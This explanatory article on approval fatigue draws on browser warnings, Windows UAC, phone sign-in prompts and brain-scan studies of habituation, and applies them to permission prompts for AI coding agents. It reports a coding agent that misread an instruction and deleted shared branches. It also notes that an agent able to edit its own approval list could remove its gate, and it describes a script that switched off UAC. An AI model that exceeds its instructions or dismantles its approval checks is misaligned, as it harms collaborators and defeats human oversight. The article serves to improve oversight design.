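# Approval fatigue: why frequent confirmation requests stop working, and what that means for AI agents

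## What an approval request is for, and how attention to it fades

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents stop before certain actions and ask a person for permission. This request is often the person's last chance to prevent a mistake. People who get many of these requests tend to approve them with less and less care, a decline known as approval fatigue.

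Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Git, the program most teams use to keep a project's history, stores branches both on the programmer's own machine and on a server the whole team shares. The agent lists the branches on the server, picks the ones whose names fit a pattern, and prepares to delete them. The programmer then sees a request to approve or reject the command `git push origin --delete login-redesign`, but may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar incident from the AI company's internal log, in which its coding agent, Claude Code, misread an instruction and deleted branches on the server.

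A permission prompt is the message an agent sends to ask for approval, and an approval gate is the point at which the agent must stop until a person answers. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works. One task, such as reorganizing an application's login code, can set off dozens of prompts.

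A reversibility-based gate requires approval only for actions that are hard or impossible to undo, so it interrupts people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which some rules block dangerous actions outright, others let low-risk actions run, and a person decides on the rest. The sorting takes account of how much damage a wrong action would do as well as whether anyone could reverse it. Under a gate like this, the agent could edit a project file without asking, since git can restore a saved earlier version, but it would have to ask before deleting a branch on the shared server. Even that deletion can be reversed if a colleague still has a copy of the branch.

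### Why ask before an irreversible step

A reversible step can be corrected later, but once the branch is permanently deleted, anything the programmer learns tomorrow about who needed it comes too late to use. The economists Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* (1974), studied this problem for land. They showed that when a decision is irreversible and its results are uncertain, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Arrow and Fisher named this quasi-option value, which the OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

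Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as a difference between two averages. Put in terms of the branch, it is

E[max(keep, delete)] − max(E[keep], E[delete])

where E stands for the expected value. In the left-hand term the programmer finds out whether anyone needs the branch and then takes the better option. In the right-hand term the programmer decides at once, going by averages. The difference is never negative, because choosing after finding out cannot do worse on average than choosing before.

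Suppose that deleting a stale branch is worth 1, deleting one a colleague needs is worth −50, keeping a branch is worth 0, and colleagues need one branch in a hundred. Deleting without asking has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.49, so a programmer going by averages would delete the branch rather than keep it. Finding out first, and deleting the branch only if nobody needs it, has an expected value of 0.99. The answer is therefore worth at most 0.50, and the question is not worth asking if the programmer's time and the interruption outweigh that. If anyone could restore the branch with no time or effort, the loss of 50 would vanish and the question would be worth nothing.

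The OECD chapter notes that there is nothing to gain from a delay that brings no new information. At an approval gate, the new information comes from the person who reads the request and compares it with what they wanted. A programmer who clicks yes without looking has waited without gaining any protection.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose an agent asks about 1,000 actions in turn, and 10 of them would do harm. A fairly careful person might answer like this:

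| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refuses | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Person approves | 2 | 970 | 972 |
| All requests | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of requests that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The catch rate is the share of harmful requests that the person refuses, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The 990 requests about harmless actions are false alarms, whether the person approves or refuses them. Anthropic reports two rates for software that reviews actions in a person's place. The false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the software lets through, or 100% minus the catch rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. In the table, these would be 20% and about 2%.

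The 97.2% approval rate in the table is, on its own, almost no evidence about safety, because someone who refused 28 requests at random would have the same approval rate and a catch rate of 2.8%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, which is consistent with either the person in the table or the one refusing at random. Detecting rubber-stamping, which means approving without an assessment that could have led to a refusal, requires knowing which requests were harmful.

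The table also shows that asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo can raise the share of harmful actions among the requests a person reviews. If 900 of the harmless actions are easy to undo and run without a prompt, the person sees 100 requests. Of those, 10% are for harmful actions, provided every harmful action still triggers a prompt.

### Four causes of lax approval

People can approve requests carelessly because they are tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests, but at least three other causes produce much the same behavior.

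Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that is repeated without consequence. Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation*, a course sheet, lists the standard features from a 1966 review by the psychologists Thompson and Spencer. The response usually drops steeply over the first few repetitions and then levels off. It recovers if the stimulus stops for a while, but fades faster the next time. It also declines faster when the stimulus is frequent or weak. Habituation spreads to similar stimuli, which probably matters most for agents, since the prompt to delete a branch may look just like the prompt to run a test. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that habituation to everyday notifications carried over to a security warning that people saw only once, and that how much carried over depended on how alike the two looked.

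An experiment on beetle pupae shows how to tell habituation from exhaustion. The pupae twist their abdomens when disturbed. In *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)*, Bernal-Gamboa, García-Salazar and Gámez (2021) kept them under a steady light for 13 minutes, and the twisting died down. The researchers then switched one group straight from light to vibration, and its twisting picked up at once. Pupae left under the light showed no recovery. If the muscles had been tired, the twisting would have stayed slow under vibration too.

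Tiredness from workload weakens attention more generally. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that reviewing an agent is hard work. The person has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, foresee unwanted results, follow a plan across many steps and remember what the agent has already done, all while trying to finish their own job. Somebody worn out by this should do worse at everything, including reviewing a kind of request they have never seen before. Rest or less work would remedy this, but redesigning the prompt would do little.

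People may also have learned to expect that the answer is yes, and they are partly right. If 1% of requests are harmful and a reader catches 80% of those, reading prevents harm once in every 125 requests. If reading each request takes 20 seconds, it saves time only when the average harmful action would take more than about 42 minutes to put right. It can therefore be sensible to skip the prompts for small, repairable edits. The expectation becomes a problem when people also rely on it to answer the request about the shared branch.

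Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve by default. Yet 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. We would expect this pattern if people weigh the odds and the stakes, whereas if they were simply tired, they should become less careful with every request. But these are self-reports, and people may take less extra care over deletions than they think. Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may come from fatigue.

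Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, can look much like a learned expectation. Mitchell and colleagues treat it as separate from approval fatigue. It can affect how a person responds to the first request they ever see.

Finally, some prompts give the user too little information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts show commands but not what those commands will do to the user's files. Its example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Even a rested, suspicious reader couldn't judge that prompt without opening the script. Of the 290 reports in the paper's analysis, 31 involved an approval prompt that gave the user too little information, and 80 involved users who had set the agent to run everything without asking. The lack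 of information isn't strictly fatigue, since it is there from the start, but people who can't make sense of the prompts have little reason to keep reading them.

### Telling the causes apart

The four causes predict different things about when care is high and what brings it back.

| Cause | Care at the first request | After a break | If only the look of the request changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation | High, unless similar messages came earlier | Returns at least in part | Returns |
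| Tiredness from workload | High if the person is rested | Returns, if the break is from all work | Stays low |
| Expectation that the answer is yes | High until harmless requests pile up | Stays low | Stays low, unless the new look signals higher stakes |
| Request the person cannot understand | Ineffective | Still ineffective | Still ineffective until the content is clearer |

Another test is to change how often requests are harmful. People who skip reading because they expect requests to be safe should start reading again after seeing a few harmful ones, but greater awareness of the danger won't help people understand a prompt they can't interpret.

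Real data seldom separate the causes this neatly. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is one of the few direct attempts to separate them. It used records from 112 primary care clinicians whose software issued reminders about recommended care. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative reminders should have accepted fewer reminders. If desensitization was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often over time. The likelihood of acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline.

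This counts somewhat against tiredness, but a clinician's yearly total of visits is a poor measure of how tired they are at a given moment. The effect of repeats fits a learned expectation, since a second reminder about the same patient seldom contains anything new, but it fits habituation about as well. The six new reminders don't rule out habituation either. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so if the new ones looked like the old ones, they may have paid little attention to them from the first day.

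It is also hard to tell why people stop catching dangerous commands in permission prompts. In a test by Anthropic, people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation, tiredness and a growing expectation that commands are harmless could each explain that drop, but none easily explains why people missed more than 80% at the start, unless they brought the habit from earlier work. To find out which cause was responsible, a study would have to give some people a rest partway through, show others a prompt that looks different, and tell others what each command would do.

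## Browser warnings and Windows permission prompts

Web browsers interrupt people much as AI agents do. The browser stops loading a page, and the user must turn back or continue. Browser makers can record these choices, so the evidence on how people respond covers tens of millions of warnings.

Most of that evidence concerns certificate warnings. When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the traffic using a protocol called SSL (newer versions are called TLS). Encryption helps little if the wrong party is at the other end, so the website must also present a certificate, a digital document in which a recognized authority vouches for the site's identity. If the browser can't verify the certificate, it halts the connection and shows a warning. Even if the website is honest, someone between it and the user, such as whoever runs the airport Wi-Fi, may be posing as the site to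 read or change the traffic.

It is hard to judge whether a browser's security warning can be safely ignored. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) write in *Improving SSL Warnings* that an informed user would consider how far to trust the local network, how sensitive their data on the site are, and whether the site is likely to have made a mistake with its certificate. A warning on a bank's page should worry people more than most, because banks rarely make such mistakes. But six non-experts in an earlier interview study mistakenly thought they could ignore warnings on bank sites because banks have good security.

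Most early warnings were false alarms. Some happened because a site's owner forgot to renew a certificate, signed their own instead of getting one from an authority, or used an address that the certificate didn't cover. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) cites earlier work which found that errors like these set off false warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular sites using SSL. Felt's slides for a talk, *Improving SSL warnings*, also list causes on the visitor's side, including wrong computer clocks, antivirus software and the login pages of public Wi-Fi.

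In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) wrote that practically 100% of certificate warnings were false alarms, having found no evidence that one had ever saved anyone from harm. Browsers loaded pages that had no certificate without a warning, so criminals had no reason to use one for a fake bank page, and nearly all fake pages had none. Real attacks did set off warnings in the following years, and Felt and colleagues mention cases involving Facebook users in Syria and users of Google and GitHub in China.

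### In the laboratory and at home

Certificate warnings did poorly in early laboratory tests. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) had 100 participants encounter the warnings while looking up information. According to Akhawe and Felt's account, 90% clicked through to their bank's site in Firefox 2, 55% in Firefox 3 and 90% in Internet Explorer 7. On a university library's site, where less was at stake, the rates were 95%, 60% and 100%. The rates varied much more by browser than by site.

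However, people in a laboratory may assume that nothing bad can happen to them. When another team repeated the study, 80% of Firefox users and 72% of Internet Explorer users clicked through the warning on their bank's website, but more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by counting what people did during their ordinary browsing. Firefox and Chrome can send usage statistics to their makers, and from users who shared theirs, the two researchers collected 25,405,944 warnings in the spring and early summer of 2013. Besides certificate warnings, they counted warnings about malware (sites that spread malicious software) and phishing (fake sites that trick people into giving away passwords). These are the click-through rates, meaning the share of warnings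 after which the user went on to the page:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox figure for certificate warnings is the least reliable, because it comes from people using a pre-release version and is based on only about 11,000 warnings, compared with 16.7 million in Chrome.

Both browsers take their malware and phishing warnings from a Google list that is hardly ever wrong, so almost all of those warnings were about real dangers. The click-through rate is therefore close to the share of dangers that users let through. Users caught roughly 77% to 93% of them, far more than the laboratory studies had led people to expect.

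The same calculation doesn't work for certificate warnings, because most of them were false alarms. Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate, like the high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, therefore doesn't show on its own that users were careless. The speed of their decisions looks worse. Of the Chrome users who continued to the site, 47% decided within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left decided within 3.5 seconds. A second and a half is too short for anyone to weigh up the network, the site and their data, although someone who saw the same warning on the same site last week may not need to.

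### Why the rates differed so widely

People mostly heeded warnings that were usually right and, in Chrome, mostly ignored those that were usually wrong, which explains part of the pattern. Chrome's malware warning fits this too. Its click-through rate varied from 11.2% to 24.9% depending on the week. Chrome showed the warning even when a well-known site had only loaded an advertisement from a malicious address, and Akhawe and Felt suspect that visitors who trusted the site didn't believe it. Firefox blocked the advertisement without showing a warning, and its click-through rate hardly changed.

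Chrome users went past certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Both groups presumably visited much the same web, so the odds can't explain the difference. Some of the gap comes from what each browser counted. Chrome didn't let users proceed at all on certain important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter, so its figures left out warnings that people would probably have heeded. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this accounts for at most 15 of the 37 percentage points.

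Firefox also remembered a decision to proceed by default, while Chrome showed the warning again on each visit. Suppose someone turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. In Firefox, that person sees two warnings and has a click-through rate of 50%. In Chrome, the same behavior produces ten warnings and a rate of 90%. The repeated warnings may also have made Chrome users pay less attention.

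Firefox required three clicks to proceed and Chrome only one, but the extra clicks probably mattered less than expected. In Firefox, 84% of the people who made the first two clicks also made the third. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks and Firefox's took one, yet people went past Chrome's more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that users decide once and seldom change their minds at later clicks.

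Google later tested how much a warning's appearance mattered by briefly running a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome. The share of warnings that users heeded rose from about 30% to 44%. Felt and colleagues report that design differences accounted for a third to a half of the gap between the browsers.

Akhawe and Felt also take the Chrome data as evidence of fatigue, with people paying less attention to warnings they see often. The most common error was a certificate from an unrecognized issuer. Users clicked through that warning 81.8% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates were about a third as common, and users clicked through those warnings 57.4% of the time, about half of the clicks coming within 2.7 seconds.

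Learned expectations explain that difference better than habituation to the look of the page, and Akhawe and Felt suggest something similar. A site that signs its own certificate triggers the warning on every visit, so its regular visitors expect it, whereas an expired certificate takes a site's regular visitors by surprise. Habituation to the look of the page should have dulled people's response to all of Chrome's certificate warnings, because they looked nearly the same apart from one paragraph.

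### What made people turn back

Felt and colleagues wanted users to understand Chrome's certificate warning or, failing that, to turn back. They replaced its technical text with a short, plain version under the heading "Your connection is not private". They then tested this text and the text of four existing browser warnings in one-question surveys, with 7,537 responses in all. One question asked whether ignoring the error while checking email might put malware on the computer or let a hacker read the email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly chose the hacker, about the same as would be expected from random guessing, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text.

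They had more success changing users' behavior. In June and July 2014, they randomly assigned some users of pre-release Chrome to different versions of the warning.

| Text | Design | Warnings heeded |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, gray background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

In the new design, the button to go back is bright blue, and the link to continue appears only after a click on "Advanced". Nearly all of the improvement came from this design, and the clearer text alone hardly changed what people did. When Google released the gray version to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

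So people turned back more often without knowing much better why. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings were about real attacks, but a change like this probably leads people to refuse both more attacks and more harmless pages. That is a reasonable trade for a browser, since missing one web page seldom does much harm. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* (2019) gives the same aim for Firefox, that users shouldn't proceed to a risky site, especially if they don't fully understand the situation. This aim would suit an AI agent less well, because a user who refuses whenever in doubt won't get much work out of the agent.

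Most Chrome users saw no more than one certificate warning a month, and at that rate the new warning remained effective for at least four months. Brain-scanning and eye-tracking studies, which repeat warnings within minutes, however, find that attention fades as people habituate. A coding agent that sends dozens of prompts during one task is much closer to those conditions.

In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, Reeder, Malkin, Egelman and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning why they had heeded or ignored it. The users' reasons were many and depended on the situation, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated. The remaining problems were a range of smaller misunderstandings. People who click by reflex may not know that they do, and will probably give some reason when asked. But the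 answers agree with the 2013 click data, in which people reacted differently to different errors.

Repeating a warning the next day wastes the time of users who have a good reason to proceed, but remembering every answer forever makes mistakes permanent. Weinberger's *A Week to Remember* (2016) found four different policies among eight major browsers for how long to remember an answer, and describes a field experiment that tested six policies over several months. Chrome settled on one week.

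### Was it rational to ignore them?

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that users who reject security advice are making a sensible choice. Following the advice costs everybody some effort, while only the few who would otherwise have become victims gain from it. Let Δp be the amount by which the advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H the harm a victim suffers. The advice is worth following only if

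yearly cost of the effort < Δp × H

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clear up, advice that prevented it completely would save the average user a tenth of an hour a year, so following the advice should take less than one second a day. Herley also estimated that phishing cost Americans $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online, which is less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Heeding certificate warnings barely reduced a user's chance of being harmed, so almost any effort was too much.

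The click-through rates partly support Herley, since users did heed the warnings that were usually right. But if users had only weighed risk and effort against benefit, the Chrome redesign shouldn't have mattered so much. It changed neither the danger nor the value of the page, and it made proceeding only slightly more work, yet users turned back in 27 more of every 100 cases. Herley's argument is stronger as advice to designers than as an explanation of how users decide.

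The calculation also depends on how often warnings appear. Someone who sees one a month and takes ten seconds to read it spends two minutes a year, worth about 24 cents at the minimum wage Herley used. Across 180 million people, that comes to roughly $43 million, so certificate attacks wouldn't have to be very common for reading to be worthwhile. If the warnings came daily and the number of attacks stayed the same, reading them would take thirty times as long for the same protection.

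Herley's H is small partly because American banks usually refund stolen money, and federal rules limit a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if the customer reports it within two days. The case for ignoring warnings is weakest for irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a branch, because nobody can restore what was lost. The case also relies on averages, and a dissident whose messages the government wants to read has far more to lose than the average user.

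### User Account Control

In Windows Vista, Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC), which requires approval before a program can make changes to the computer itself. Most people had been running Windows with administrator rights all the time, so any program they started, including a malicious one, had those rights too. Under UAC, even an administrator's programs start with ordinary rights. When a program needs more, for example to install software, the screen dims and a dialog blocks everything else until the user answers. An administrator only has to click, but someone with a standard account needs an administrator's password.

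Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* reports that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator rights. So on most computers, the person who triggered the prompt also approved it, with one click.

Microsoft's *User Account Control* explains that UAC was also meant to help developers stop writing programs that relied on administrator rights, which they had long done, often without meaning to. It did this well. According to figures that Microsoft published in 2008, summarized in OSNews' *Rethinking User Account Control*, the number of applications setting off prompts had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149 by August of that year, and the share of sessions with a prompt had fallen from 50% to 33%.

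The number of applications that triggered prompts fell by nearly four-fifths, but the share of sessions with a prompt fell by only a third, probably partly because Windows itself caused 40% of the prompts. OSNews concluded that UAC was performing its function perfectly. The figures suggest that UAC changed what developers did, but a count of prompts can't show whether users refused anything harmful.

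In a user study with interviews, Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov (2010) found that most participants did not understand Windows User Account Control (UAC) prompts or consider them carefully. Most were also unaware of low-privilege accounts or had no motivation to use them. A UAC prompt names the program that wants administrator rights but, like many coding agents' prompts, doesn't show what the program will do once the user approves. People who found the prompts too irritating could switch UAC off, much as some users of coding agents now choose modes that skip every prompt.

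Microsoft promised that Windows 7 would show fewer prompts, 29% fewer according to Computerworld's *Windows 7 will nag users 29% less often, Microsoft claims*. Slashdot's *Microsoft Caves, Will Change UAC In Windows 7* quotes Microsoft's Jon DeVaan as saying that people find the prompts irritating once they see more than two in a session. People may stop reading the prompts well before they get annoyed, or well after. Under the new default, a prompt still appeared when a program tried to make changes to the computer, such as installing software, but no longer when users changed Windows settings themselves. Microsoft's *Changes in User Account Control* adds that people with standard accounts could do more without an administrator's approval, and that administrators could adjust how often the prompts appeared.

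The new default relied on Windows to distinguish a user's actions from a program's. In early 2009 two bloggers, Long Zheng and Rafael Rivera, showed that it couldn't always do so. Their short script imitated the user's keystrokes and switched UAC off without triggering a prompt, because the UAC level was itself one of the exempt Windows settings. Microsoft first defended the design, then agreed to require approval for changing the UAC level. This left a broader weakness, because Windows 7 silently gave administrator rights to some of its own programs, and malicious software that was already running could exploit those programs to gain the same rights.

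An agent's approval gate could fail in the same way. If an agent can edit project files without asking, and one of those files lists the actions that need approval, the agent can remove the gate without anyone agreeing to it.

Windows 11 kept the adjustable levels and the Windows 7 default. In 2024 Microsoft announced a stricter option called administrator protection. With it, Windows no longer grants administrator rights silently, and the user has to confirm with a PIN, a fingerprint or their face each time a program needs them. Users see more prompts than under the default, and each one takes more effort. The option should stop some malicious software from gaining rights unnoticed, but it gives people no more information about what they are approving.

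### Sign-in approvals on phones

A fingerprint shows that the right person answered a request, but they may still have answered without thinking. People can also approve sign-ins without thinking. Many organizations send a notification to an employee's phone when somebody enters that employee's password, and the sign-in goes ahead only if the employee taps "approve". An attacker who has stolen the password can keep triggering these notifications, and repeated requests have led some users to approve false ones.

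Number matching requires more than an absent-minded yes to approve a sign-in. The sign-in page displays a number, often two digits long, and the employee has to type it into the phone. If an attacker is signing in, the number is on the attacker's screen, so the employee doesn't know what to type. A guess at two digits succeeds about once in a hundred tries. The method can still fail if the attacker phones the employee, pretends to be the help desk and reads the number out.

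Adding number matching to an agent's prompts would achieve little. The method works because only the person signing in can see the number, but a programmer using an agent started the session and would see it. They could copy a number beside the command to delete `login-redesign` just as easily if the deletion were a mistake. A closer equivalent would be to ask the programmer, before showing the command, whether to delete the branch from their own machine or from the shared server. The agent could then go ahead only if the command matched the answer.

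## Repeated warnings in the brain scanner and over weeks of phone use

Browser records show whether people clicked through a warning, but not whether they looked at it first. A research group centered on Brigham Young University in Utah has measured this more directly, using brain scanners, eye trackers and mouse movements. The group also followed people's decisions on their own phones for three weeks. The researchers had planted dangerous requests, so they could calculate what share of them people caught.

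### Fading attention

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain, which researchers use as a measure of neural activity. When a person sees the same picture again, many of the areas that process it respond less than before. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression and treat it as a sign of habituation.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people security warnings in a scanner. Activity in the brain's visual processing centers dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling with each repeat. The response faded less when they used a "polymorphic" warning they had designed, which changes its appearance as it repeats. Anderson, Vance and colleagues (2016), in *From Warning to Wallpaper*, found the same effect in brain scans of 25 people. They then tested the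 four variations that had held attention best on 80 people using their own computers. One added a symbol such as an exclamation mark, one turned the background red, and two made the warning jiggle or grow as it appeared. People's mouse movements suggested that attention to these warnings also faded less.

News coverage of the 2015 study drew a sharp reply on a cryptography mailing list. In *fighting designs in habituation since 1883*, Böck (2015) objected that the study had few participants and that probably nobody had replicated it or registered its methods in advance. The group has since found the decline in two more samples, of 15 and 22 people, and other laboratories have long observed repetition suppression with sounds, faces and simple objects. The basic effect is therefore well supported, but the evidence for the advantage of warnings that change depends much more on this one group's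 work.

### Why people don't choose it

According to the theory behind these studies, the brain forms a model of a stimulus when it first appears, automatically compares later stimuli with that model, and responds more weakly the more closely they match.

Neuroscientists disagree about how this happens. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020), in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, describe two accounts. Neurons that have just fired may respond less for a while, or the brain may predict what is coming and respond mostly to surprises. *Overlapping multivoxel patterns for two levels of visual expectation* supports the role of prediction, because suppression in its experiment was stronger when repeats were common than when they were rare. If prediction matters, a coding session in which every prompt looks the same is close to the worst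 case. The brain is predicting what will appear on the screen here, which is different from expecting that the answer should be yes. An agent that sends many harmless prompts teaches the user to do both.

In their 2017 report *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues call habituation an "obligatory" response rather than willful carelessness. They conclude that training people to try harder won't be enough on its own. Their participants were told to rate each warning and had nothing obvious to gain by ignoring it, yet their response to the warnings still fell.

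This is good evidence that people don't choose to look less, but it doesn't show that they can't control what they click. Someone who recognizes a familiar warning at a glance can still refuse it, and a weaker response may partly mean that the warning has become easier to recognize.

Making a message more alarming may not slow the decline either. Kirwan and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary software screenshots, six times each. The warnings produced more activity than the screenshots did in several brain regions, including the anterior insula, which other research links to anticipating something bad. But the response in those regions faded about as fast for the warnings as for the screenshots, while activity rose in areas associated with mind wandering.

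### Five days of scans

A single session can't show whether attention returns overnight, so Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people aged 19 to 29 at the same time of day on five consecutive days (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Each day the participants saw 20 warnings four times each in a fixed form, and another 20 four times each with a different variation every time. They also saw 100 images of ordinary software, 20 of them new that day. The researchers could use the new images to separate habituation from fatigue, because if people were only getting tired, their response to these images should have faded too.

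An eye tracker counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The average number per warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, and more than half of that drop came between the first day and the second. After a day without warnings, people averaged about 0.37 more fixations on a warning than at its last showing, too few to offset the decline from further showings. Brain activity in the scans also recovered between days, but by the fifth day the researchers could no longer detect a recovery.

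The changing warnings slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Within a day, each further showing reduced the number of fixations by about 0.31 for a fixed warning and 0.20 for a changing one. Over the whole week, the reductions were closer, at roughly 0.12 and 0.09 per showing. Attention didn't recover any better overnight for changing warnings than for fixed ones. Still, four simple variations were enough to keep some advantage all week, even though people saw each one repeatedly.

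### Three weeks of decisions

For their field experiment, Vance and colleagues built an Android app store and told students it had no connection to the research. Every weekday for three weeks, each student had to install three apps from a new category on their own phone and rank them. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested.

Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting their photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling their browsing data. The students passed a quiz on these before starting. The instructions also warned that they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many apps with such permissions. No app did anything harmful.

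The analysis covers 102 students, who saw 7,248 warnings, or about five each per weekday. Of these warnings, 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. For 55 students the warning always looked the same, while for the other 47 it varied among 16 designs, half of them animated. The catch rate, here the share of warnings with a forbidden permission at which the student canceled the installation, developed as follows:

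| Warning | Catch rate at the start | Catch rate after three weeks | Change in the odds of refusing, per warning seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 87% | 55% | −2.7% |
| Changing | 87% | 76% | −1.2% |

The last column, which comes from the researchers' statistical model, shows how a loss too small to notice at each warning adds up. A catch rate of 87% means odds of about 6.7 refusals to one approval. The average student saw about 71 warnings, and lowering the odds by 2.7% for each one brings them to about one to one, or a catch rate near 50%. For the changing warning, the same calculation gives about 74%. Both results are close to the measured rates.

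Students' odds of refusing a risky warning were roughly twice as high after a day or more without any warnings, although this estimate is imprecise.

The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. In a survey at the end, they rated their concern about the forbidden permissions at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the harmless ones. Yet by then, those who saw the fixed warning were approving almost half of the requests they had been told to refuse.

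Habituation may not be the only reason. Since nothing bad ever happened, the students may have learned that the forbidden permissions were harmless and that nobody was going to take away their credit. Vance and colleagues reply that this was equally true for both groups, yet the group with changing warnings stayed much more careful. This is a good argument that appearance accounts for much of the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but it doesn't explain why the catch rate also fell by 11 points among students whose warnings kept changing. Some of that drop may be leftover habituation, and some may come from boredom with the task or from learning to expect no consequences. The changing designs may also have helped for reasons other than novelty, since a red background suggests danger and an animation can delay the click.

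### From ordinary notifications to warnings

*The Fog of Warnings* reports a 2019 experiment on how far habituation spreads from everyday notifications to a new warning. Vance and colleagues paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into animated and photographic ones. After each picture, a notification reported the person's score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. Once, a message with security implications appeared instead, and it seemed to be set off by the website that the picture came from. Half of the participants saw it after their first picture, before any notifications, and the other half saw it after 14 notifications.

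These are the approximate click-through rates, worked out from the odds in the paper:

| Message | Resemblance to the notification | With no notifications before | After 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Strong | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Fairly strong | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Weak | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | Weak | 3% | 3% |

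The rise is clear for the location message but only just statistically significant for the extension. The differences in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, much as the mealworm experiment switched from light to vibration. People responded to the duck about as quickly after 14 notifications as at the start, which is evidence against both tiredness and a general habit of clicking faster.

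The comparison between the messages is harder to interpret, because they differed in what they asked as well as in how they looked. People might have refused an unexpected program file however familiar the box was, because such a file is alarming. In December 2025, Vance and colleagues published an article with nearly the same title, reporting two field experiments and another fMRI study. They again found that habituation spreads, and that a distinct appearance or a different way of responding reduces the spread. They also argue that because the process is unconscious, habituation can spread even when a person knows that a warning isn't an ordinary notification.

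Vance has suggested having users respond in a different way, such as by swiping in an unusual pattern or smashing virtual glass with a hammer, according to the Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*. So an agent's request to delete a shared branch shouldn't appear in the same box, with the same button in the same place, as a request to run a test. A distinct box would probably lose its effect if the agent used it several times an hour.

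### Requests that arrive at a bad moment

A warning can also fail the first time it appears if the person is thinking about something else. Psychologists use the term dual-task interference for the drop in performance when people attempt two tasks at once, even simple ones. One explanation is that the tasks share a limited mental capacity, and another is that both need the same mental process, which can handle only one at a time.

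In *More Harm Than Good?* (2016), Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues used a brain scanner to study how people respond to security warnings that interrupt another task. Participants had to remember a seven-digit code, and some of the warnings appeared while they were doing so, according to Sophos' *Why people ignore security alerts up to 87% of the time* (2016). During these interruptions, activity was much lower in the medial temporal lobe, which people need to recall what they have learned, including what they know about security. The larger the drop, the more likely people were to disregard the warning. When the warning came immediately after the memory task, activity was about as high as when the warning was the only task.

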